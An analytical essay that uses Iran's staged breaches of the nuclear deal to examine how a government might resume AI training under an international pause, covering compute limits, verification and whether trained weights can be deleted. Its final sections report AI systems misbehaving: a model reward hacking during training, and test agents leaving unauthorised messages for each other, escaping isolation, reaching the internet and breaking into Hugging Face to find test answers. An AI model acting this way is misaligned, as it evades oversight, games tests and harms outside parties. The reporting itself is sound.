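The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. It has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

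The E3's power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. That summer they offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and they triggered snapback by notifying the Security Council on 28 August. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed and failed without a veto. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September, but Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

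### The noncompliance finding and the Security Council

The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026, but the resolution the Board adopted that month, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only recalls the earlier finding. The Board passed the 2026 resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

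The finding was based on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, not on the five steps. Inspectors had begun asking about these matters while the steps were under way. An IAEA assessment of May 2025 had found clear evidence of past violations at such sites but none of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The JCPOA's limits were separate commitments, so Iran could have kept to all of them and still faced this finding.

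The Board waited more than a year before reporting the finding to the Security Council. The E3 and the United States said in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that they had wanted to give Iran time to change course. But Iran kept refusing access to its enrichment plants and uranium. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

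The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it. The vote may therefore have few practical consequences, especially as the old UN sanctions had already returned. Iran, which had kept inspections largely intact during the five steps, was now using them to bargain. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said it was willing to accept inspections as part of a diplomatic agreement.

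### The war and the position in early December 2026

The United States and Israel began a much larger war with massive strikes on Iran in late February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, and the United States blockaded Iran by sea. In June the two governments signed a memorandum. Higashi (2026), in *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, describes its main terms:

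- Iran would reopen the strait, and the United States would waive sanctions on Iranian oil exports at the same time.
- The United States would end its blockade.
- Within 60 days, the two governments would agree on the nuclear programme, the removal of all American sanctions and the return of Iran's frozen assets.

Seven years after its first nuclear step, Iran was still asking to sell its oil. Abdalla (2026) reported in *Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires* that the negotiating deadline passed in mid-August without an agreement.

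It is not even clear whether the war has ended. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the June memorandum ended it, but Reuters was still describing the two countries as at war in mid-November. Major fighting had paused by then, but the blockade continued. Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, reported that Trump was counting on economic pain to force concessions, while Iran was waiting for Washington to move first.

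On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had been involved in the negotiations, to focus on domestic matters. Vance had proposed direct talks in a letter to Iran, but Araghchi, now foreign minister, saw no need to meet yet. Mediators were still working at the start of December. According to Higashi, the United States wants one comprehensive deal, while Iran wants to exchange concessions step by step.

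IAEA inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. They were also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had also noticed regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran stores its highly enriched uranium.

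Iran told the UN nuclear agency that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. It also feared that its enemies would use inspectors' findings to choose targets. But it affirmed a "firm commitment" to full inspections once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran made a similar offer in 2019, but the other governments now have no independent way of knowing what it has done in the meantime.

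Leaving the NPT remains a threat. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and the deputy speaker said parliament would consider it. In mid-November, Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quoted a senior member who was still pressing for withdrawal.

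Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that, on instructions from more senior officials, Iran would not leave the treaty. He argued that a country should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could harm the country, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Iran has threatened to leave on and off for almost seven years but has not done so.

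### Did the tactic work?

Supporters of the tactic can argue that it kept diplomacy going. A year of full compliance had produced only INSTEX, which was slow and underfunded. After Iran had taken two steps, France was offering $15 billion, and later in 2019 more European governments put money into INSTEX. All the participants still wanted to preserve the deal in January 2020, and the E3 opposed Washington over snapback that September. The deal still existed and could be restored when Biden took office.

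This is a good case for the period up to 2022, but Iran wanted economic relief, and talks were only a way to get it. The American election may also have done more than Iran's steps to bring about the Vienna talks, since Biden had offered to return to the deal anyway.

American officials called the steps nuclear extortion, and critics can point out that they left neither side better off. Iran got one shipment of medicine, lost European goodwill and faced a formal complaint. The United States achieved none of its aims, including an end to enrichment. But France was ready to pay, and Araghchi had named a price that matched its offer. The E3 lacked American permission and were not simply refusing to reward a breach. Iran did not stop when it was refused, and its programme grew much faster after 2020.

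A third view is that the tactic was sound but Iran aimed it at governments that could not deliver what it wanted. The French loan is the best evidence, because French and Iranian officials said openly that it depended on Washington. INSTEX is weaker evidence, because it failed partly for lack of will. American penalties created the problem, but European governments chose not to invest much in solving it.

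Iran had good reason to foresee that the E3 could not meet its demands. By May 2019 SWIFT had disconnected many Iranian banks, and European purchases of Iranian oil were ending. Iran's tactic was hardly sound in these conditions, because it depended on the E3 being able to provide what Iran wanted. The E3 could therefore only wait or retaliate, and they waited before retaliating.

Iran may, however, have been using the E3 to reach Washington. Rabiei's remark about American approval fits this, and Trump briefly seemed open to a loan in August 2019. If so, targeting the E3 made more sense, though it was still unlikely to work. On balance, the third view best explains why the steps brought no relief in 2019 and 2020, but it reflects worse on Iran's judgement than the view's supporters acknowledge.

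### What the five steps caused

The five steps led directly to the E3's complaint of January 2020 and to that year's larger stock of low-enriched uranium and shorter breakout time. Enrichment to 60% and the cuts in inspection were separate decisions by Iran's parliament and later governments, often made in response to killings, sabotage or censure. The finding over undeclared sites came from a different dispute.

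The centrifuges are the clearest link to what followed. Iran made its first 60% uranium at the Natanz pilot plant, in the larger cascades of IR-4 and IR-6 machines that it had begun installing as research under the third step. It could also further enrich the low-enriched uranium it had accumulated. And by breaking every major limit without triggering snapback, Iran had learned that the E3 would tolerate a good deal, which may have made its later moves look safer than they were.

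The failure to win relief may also have helped Iran's hardliners politically. Rouhani's government had promised that limited pressure would work, and when it did not, hardliners could more easily argue for stronger measures. But Trump's sanctions and the killings of Soleimani and Fakhrizadeh would have helped them anyway.

The E3 decided to restore UN sanctions in response to Iran's conduct both during and after the five steps of 2019–2020. In their August 2025 notification, they said Iran had failed to keep its commitments since 2019. But their conditions that summer for postponing snapback concerned talks with the United States, access for inspectors and Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran had restricted inspections and enriched uranium to 60% only after the five steps.

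## How a member could resume restricted AI training step by step

Iran could break the nuclear deal one piece at a time because the deal set several separate limits, most of them numerical. A dissenting member of a pause agreement would need a similar list of rules to do the same. Governments have not written one, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

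### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would check compliance, much as the IAEA did in Iran. The training limits are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

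| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any model, below 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban starts at a low level of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods get more out of each operation every year. Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, and many had published weights. Governments could not stop people from using those models but could stop anyone from training them much further, which is why further training has a separate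 cap.

For a run in the middle band, a developer would first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could still use their chips to run existing models (inference).

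Inspectors would then have to tell inference from training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still run a model for users but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. A site's operator could also account for the hours its chips had run and show that too few were left unexplained for a violation. In 2024 most such methods still needed years of development, though inspectors with enough physical access could partly make up for the missing technology.

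The draft restricts research too, including work on general training methods, spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.

### Plan A and a joint project

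The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes a scenario, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments first declare their chips and pause all new training runs. After long negotiations, they allow training again on the condition that companies open their research to everyone.

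From then on, both countries would raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario. In the mid-2030s they would stop again, once AI was about as able as the best human experts. They would use that AI for roughly a decade to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

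Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* outlines a project in which member governments would invest in return for shares, and outside which they would ban all frontier training. One purpose, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is to have only one developer for a time, so that it can slow down or pause for a few months without a rival overtaking it.

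| | Draft agreement | Plan A | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing owners, in declared sites that inspectors can enter | Companies, in data centres that both governments can audit | The project, with half its data centres in the United States and kill switches for every founding member |
| Weights | Developers, who give the technical body copies from monitored runs on request | Companies, which publish their methods but not their weights | Founding members, each with one part of an encrypted whole |
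| Vote | The United States and China, by consensus | No set procedure | The United States has 52%; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and of founding members |

Under the draft agreement or Plan A, a dissenting government with large data centres and skilled developers on its territory has everything it needs to do a training run alone. In the joint project, it would have only part of the shared model's weights, so it could not train that model further. It could still train a new model on the project's chips in its own country, unless another founder used a kill switch first.

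If ending a pause counted as an ordinary decision in the joint project, the United States could do it with its own 52% of the votes, without breaking any rules. If it counted as a major decision, the United States would need its allies' votes. If they refused, it could still try to resume training on the half of the project's chips located on American soil.

### Who decides that the pause may end

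Members would sign a pause expecting it to end, so they would probably argue over when it should. Finke reviewed earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most only have rules for a government that wants to leave before the others think the goal has been met. Criteria for ending the whole treaty mattered less in those cases, since nobody expects a ban on biological weapons, for example, to become unnecessary.

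Finke compares several conditions for raising a limit on training compute. The best guide to the danger is not the easiest to verify.

| Condition | How well it tracks the danger | How easily members can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium |

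Even a concrete safety test can leave room for argument. In one that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the test to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If members had made this test their condition, one of them could have declared it met after the first round, and its partners could have disputed that after the second.

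Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits they propose once alignment research has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods work. They don't specify how many years are enough or which experts count, and governments could argue about both for a long time.

The voting rule matters at least as much as the condition. In the draft agreement, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's proposals, so one government could keep the limit in force indefinitely. The draft makes it easier to tighten the pause in an emergency than to end it, because the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately where delay would be dangerous, though the change would last only thirty days without the council's approval.

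Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Since an extension would need agreement, a dissenting member could wait for the pause to lapse. That member would have far less reason to break the limits than under a pause that continues until everyone votes to end it.

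Plan A has no such rule in either direction. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal, because the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor each other's chips but not how they would settle disagreements. The post quotes an episode from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout and bargain until Xi Jinping accepts a ban on both sides. In general, the world bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

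The post argues that a treaty should narrow what governments have to bargain over, and that they will hesitate to sign one that leaves everything open. It adds that the treaty lacks a set procedure because any procedure the United States could accept would tend to be unacceptable to China. In a reply under the post, one of the scenario's creators writes that the team debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better idea, and thinks even this arrangement is better than none. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the plan to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly despite deep mistrust.

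The critic's argument is stronger in the case of a dissenting member. Constant contact helps allies who want the same result, as in a war against a common enemy, but it helps less when one side wants to end the pause and the other does not. If clout decides the outcome, a government has a reason to show that it can resume training alone, and it can do so by breaking limits one at a time. Even the project's side, in a reply under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040 at around 50%.

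*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a purely national proposal, would give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training. Developers would have to make an affirmative case for safety at each checkpoint before continuing. The board would get its authority from the US Congress, but a joint project has no legislature above its members.

### A hypothetical series of steps

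No government has taken or announced steps like those below, which are based on the rules of the draft agreement. The member announces each step in advance, lets inspectors stay, and offers to stop if its partners agree to a higher limit.

| Stage | What the member does | Rule broken | What inspectors would see | What the member gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gathers chips at one declared site, collects data, completes approved runs | None | Notified chip transfers and approved runs | A practised team and a site ready for use |
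| Step 1 | Reopens prohibited research on training methods at a named laboratory | The research ban | Staff, projects and records | More capability from each operation |
| Step 2 | Trains a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP without approval | The approval rule | A run they had not approved, on declared chips | A larger trial of its new methods |
| Step 3 | Trains an existing model further with 2 × 10²³ FLOP | The cap on further training | A run at twice the cap | A better version of a model that may already be strong |
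| Step 4 | Trains a new model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The ban on large runs | A run 10% over the limit | A modest model and a kept promise |
| Step 5 | Trains a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP | The ban on large runs | A very large site in use for weeks | Possibly the most capable model in the world |

The partners would probably know from the member's preparations that a series of steps was coming, and could block some of it before the first step. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body has to approve the move. If inspectors had slowed the connections between chips, the member would also have to replace those connections, which would itself be a breach.

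Reopening research looks like the mildest step, and it resembles Iran's work on advanced centrifuges in September 2019. It also gives inspectors the least to measure, because research has nothing comparable to uranium purity. Under Plan A, this step might not break any rule, because companies may do a good deal of research as long as they publish it. A member would have to start instead with a practice the others had banned, such as the continual learning in the 2031 episode.

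The unapproved run in step 2 might be the easiest to defend. The draft allows runs of this size, and the member would be overriding only a refusal by American or Chinese inspectors. If the inspectors had approved similar runs elsewhere, other governments might sympathise with the member.

Step 3 involves less compute than step 2 but could be more dangerous. Suppose the existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Another 2 × 10²³ FLOP adds only 2%, but it builds on everything the model can already do. Scher and colleagues worry that a future method might make much better use of this extra training, with little warning.

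Step 4 is the nearest equivalent to Iran's 205 kg of uranium, which was 2.2 kg over the limit. With the methods of 2025, the resulting model would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, so it would pose very little threat to other countries. However, the draft requires members to *assume* that any unauthorised training beyond the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. The JCPOA had no such rule, so Iran could treat its excess as trivial and its partners were free to agree. Under the draft, the partners would have promised in advance not to treat any breach as minor, which makes it much harder for a member to start with a small one.

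Most of the pressure would come from the prospect of step 5. The member could lengthen the series by adding steps before it, at two, five or ten times the limit. As with Iran's steps, each run completed as announced would make the next announcement more believable, but it would also bring the member closer to a run that its partners might not tolerate.

Iran wanted to sell oil and had no practical use for uranium enriched to 4.5%, but a dissenting member would want to train AI, and each step would let it do so. Its partners might reasonably suspect that its offer to stop was a pretext. To be believed, the member would have to ask for something it could not get by training alone, such as a higher limit for everyone with shared inspections, and halt training while the others considered the request.

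### Three days for a training run

A run at the limit could be over very quickly. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft uses for counting. Assume that about 40% of this goes into useful training, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For 10,000 such chips,

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds

which is about 2.9 days. The same arithmetic gives the length of each run in the series.

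| Run | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (5 × 10²³ FLOP) | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Step 3 (2 × 10²³ FLOP) | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Step 4 (1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 3.2 days | 7.6 hours |
| Step 5 (10²⁶ FLOP) | 289 days | 29 days |

The right-hand column is optimistic for the smaller runs, because developers cannot spread a short run efficiently over so many chips. But sites of that size exist. Scher and colleagues mention data centres with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent as the hardest to hide.

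Iran left about sixty days between steps, and its uranium stock took months to build up. In sixty days, 10,000 chips could complete about twenty training runs at the limit. The E3 started the dispute procedure nine days after Iran's fifth step, which was quick by diplomatic standards but long enough for three such runs.

The whole effort would take longer than the training run itself, because developers also have to assemble data, test their code on smaller runs and fix what fails. Inspectors would be watching the site during that time. A member that wanted to bargain could also wait sixty days between steps, as Iran did. But its partners would then be relying on its patience, whereas Iran's could rely partly on the time centrifuges take to enrich uranium.

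A long pause could make this worse. If companies keep building data centres for inference, more chips will be available when someone decides to train. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a race resumed after a pause might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Tom Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder", according to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which suggests a version of the plan that limits chips more than research. Plan A itself would have the new data centres destroyed if the deal fails.

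### Why compute measures danger less well than enrichment

Iran's partners could roughly estimate how much each breach changed breakout time. The units also kept the same meaning over the years, so 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% was as far from a bomb in 2020 as in 2015.

AI has no equivalent measure. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling to a third each year. At that rate, two years into a pause, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the pause began. After five years, the same run would match one that was originally 243 times larger. The ban on research should slow this decline, which is its main purpose, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

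Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven. If a member made a similar discovery in step 1, a training run below the limit could matter more than one well above it without the discovery, and inspectors would still record a legal amount of compute.

A member with models that can do AI research could make progress without any training run for inspectors to find. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a model's main training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that governments may later have to monitor further training and inference too. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By July 2026, though, Kokotajlo was saying that AI companies were automating their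 own jobs before anyone else's.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Inspectors can, however, count compute in advance. That count is good enough to show that a member has broken a rule, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the breach does. This is a serious weakness for a tactic built on graded pressure, because one partner might see a run 10% over the limit as a symbolic gesture while another sees the start of a catastrophe, and neither could prove the other wrong.

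### The dissenting member's legal ground

Iran's legal arguments all relied on other parties' failure to meet their obligations. A dissenting member could not make the same argument, because its partners would not breach the agreement by keeping the limit in force. It would need grounds in the agreement itself or in the general law of treaties.

General treaty law gives a member little basis for resuming restricted training step by step. Finke cites two default rules from the Vienna Convention. Under Article 54, a treaty ends as its own terms provide or when all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a government may not leave a treaty that has no provision for withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even a right to leave would not entitle a member to stay and ignore one of the limits.

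Article 44 of the Convention is a further obstacle to resuming training step by step. A government with a ground for suspending a treaty must generally suspend all of it. It may suspend particular clauses only if, among other things, they are separable from the rest and were not essential to the other parties' consent. The limit on training would be the main reason anyone signed. Iran avoided this problem because the JCPOA itself mentioned stopping performance "in whole or in part".

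The remaining argument is a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. In that case, a member could fairly argue that the limit no longer served its purpose, though its partners would probably have noticed the change too. The argument is much weaker for a government that thinks AI has become safe enough, because it fails if the parties foresaw the change. They would have foreseen progress in safety research, especially if they had listed it as a condition for ending the pause.

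But such a condition could help the member in another way. If the agreement *required* the limit to rise once a system passed a certain test, and the partners refused to raise it after a system passed, they would be the ones failing to meet their obligations. The member's position would then start to look like Iran's. The draft agreement doesn't create this opening, because it gives council members the right to veto a higher threshold.

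Broken promises about benefits could serve the same purpose. Under Plan A, other countries would accept the rules in exchange for access to AI systems and a share of the wealth they produce, and Forethought's members would receive returns on their investment. A government that did not get these benefits would have a complaint much like Iran's about oil and banking, and could reduce its own commitments until its partners delivered them. But the natural remedy would be to deliver the benefits, and a member whose real aim was to end the pause would still have no legal grounds for ending it.

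## Whether resumed AI training could be undone

Zarif could call Iran's steps reversible because they had mostly produced centrifuges and enriched uranium, which inspectors could count and weigh. Only the experience of running advanced centrifuges was sure to last. A dissenting member that resumed AI training would mainly produce information. It could stop a run within minutes, but it would still have everything listed in the table below. The times in the table are rough estimates.

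| What the training leaves behind | Can the member undo it? | Could its partners check? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, by deleting every copy | Only for the copies they know about | Minutes |
| Methods | No, though it could stop using them | Barely | No amount of time is enough |
| Staff experience | Only by moving people to other work | Partly, through interviews | Weeks, and no longer to move them back |
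| Chips | Yes, by switching them off or removing them | Yes, at declared sites | Hours to switch off, weeks to remove |
| Uses already made of the model | Rarely | Only for the uses they know about | Depends on the use |

### Why deletion is hard to prove

An engineer can erase a set of weights in minutes. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that even if every copy were gone, other governments might have no way to confirm it. The weights of the best openly published models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes. Developers also save intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a run, so inspectors would have to account for many files.

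Uranium is easier to track than model weights. Inspectors can compare the amount that goes into a cascade with the amount that comes out, and any missing material leaves a gap in the accounts. Copying weights uses nothing up, so it leaves no gap. Inspectors could watch an engineer wipe one disk and still not know whether other disks held copies.

A hidden copy would also be easy to use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. If the model were dangerous, the partners would have to monitor even small clusters. Barnett works at the institute that drafted the treaty discussed above and wants governments to keep the option of strict limits, but the point about copying doesn't depend on support for those limits.

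How much a hidden copy matters depends on the model. A run 10% over the draft treaty's limit would produce a weak model, and a hidden copy of it would do little harm. Deleting that model would also achieve little, because the member could train it again in about three days on 10,000 chips. Repeating a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take more than nine months, so deleting the resulting model would be a real concession. But the member's partners could not safely take that deletion on trust.

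### Joint custody of the weights

The partners would be in a better position if they had controlled the weights from the beginning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes a simple form of such control. The trust would keep a hash of the finished weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company running the computers could then check that a developer was using the model it had declared. But a hash cannot show that no other copy of the weights exists.

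A stronger remedy is to keep the weights inside one site from the first checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart suggest tight security to stop weights leaving a data centre, along with close monitoring of what happens inside. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. If anyone tampered with the processor, its enclosure would destroy it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

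In the joint project that Forethought outlines, each founding member would hold one part of the encrypted weights. If the file were unreadable without every part, any member could make it permanently unreadable by destroying its own part. That member would still have to trust that nobody had copied the weights before encryption or from the chips' memory during the run, so custody would have to begin before the run finished.

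Handing over a readable copy would create a new problem, because the partners would then have the model too. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on recovering personal data from trained models, counts weights shared with a known partner among the releases that nobody can withdraw.

Parts of such a system already exist for other purposes. The same paper describes controlled environments that keep sensitive training data inside and release only the trained model, after checks adapted from those used for official statistics. AI companies also guard their weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. None of this would stop a government that controlled the site from copying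 the weights. Data centres that rival governments all trust, like the jointly audited sites in Plan A, are still only a proposal.

A dissenting member could offer joint custody before its first run, which would make its promise to stop much easier to believe. Its partners might hesitate, because helping to guard a forbidden run could look like consent. But if they refused, they would have no good way to confirm a deletion later.

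### Methods, people and chips

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards in training without doing the task. The company went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn the behaviour again. Its engineers kept what they had learned from the discarded training. A government returning to compliance would likewise keep what it had learned from its training runs.

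Those lessons could matter more than the weights. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. The high end is sixtyfold. At that rate, after a year of reopened research, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 6 × 10²⁵. These estimates are for the whole field, and one country's laboratory would probably make less progress. Inspectors could keep the new methods out of approved runs, but the member would still have them the next time it broke the limit, and could use them in the smallest runs, which would need no approval.

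Barnett rates progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, but the failure of restrictions on research as only difficult to reverse. The partners could get a laboratory closed again, but its researchers would still know their results. Those researchers would be easier to monitor because few people can currently advance the frontier, though some could move to a country outside the agreement. Monitoring people would also be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

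A company can quickly move staff to other work and back again. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it, along with researchers who had been training models. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

Chips are the easiest to deal with. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a government could switch off or disconnect its chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This concession would cost the government whatever it earned by running models on the chips. It would work only at sites the inspectors know about. Barnett thinks that spreading chips widely might be effectively irreversible, and that recovering them from hidden sites would take a great deal of political will.

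Before its owner deletes it, the model may also have written software, made a scientific discovery or produced answers that developers used to train another model. Deleting the first model removes none of these, and the partners might not know what to look for.

### Plan A's destructible data centres

If the deal in Plan A collapsed, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's new data centres, so neither could race with the chips it had added. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If China moved to seize the American sites, the people inside would presumably destroy the chips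 to keep them out of enemy hands, and vice versa. Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres near Washington.

Each country would keep a reserve of chips based on what it had before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that, in the plan's figures for 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's chips and 80% of the reserves, while China would have 20% of the chips and 8% of the reserves. Destroying all the chips outside the reserves would cut China's stock from more than half the size of the American one to a tenth, so China would have a strong reason not to trigger the destruction, even if the United States had cheated.

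Forethought also doubts that the destruction would come in time. Detection might take days, during which a cheating government could copy its weights and methods elsewhere. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown codes. Fear of retaliation stops a government from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A the same fear would stop it from punishing a violation, since the violator would destroy its data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

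Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and thinks it should be, so that governments would use this power only to stop something they feared even more. They would handle lesser disputes with tariffs and other ordinary pressure. Plan A would also have companies publish logs of their research in real time, which should make violations much quicker to spot.

Other critics doubt the arrangement would be stable. The post *AI 2040*, which called the plan half a deal, points out that a government less dependent on AI could trigger the destruction simply to weaken its rival. Radar can detect a missile launch, but nobody has an equally clear signal that AI development has become dangerous, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations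 rather than sovereign countries. Kokotajlo answers that other countries would volunteer in return for money or influence over AI. That is plausible, but it implies that the hosts would have demands of their own.

Plan A's method would do little against a series of small steps. On Kokotajlo's account, no government would wreck its economy over a run 10% above a limit. Even if one did, it would destroy only the chips, which were already the easiest part to reverse. The member could keep its weights and methods.

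### Harm during training and testing

A model can also do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and the models were apparently looking for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

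According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started during a training run on 12 May, when an AI agent left an unauthorised message for other agents. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet without permission. One team noticed some of this at the time, but investigators did not uncover the full sequence until after a security alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks later. Most of the runs in a dissenting member's series would be over long before eight weeks had passed.

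Some consequences were permanent. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test material into a public dataset. But this happened partly because precautions failed. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold in the normal ChatGPT setup, and that its newer monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach.

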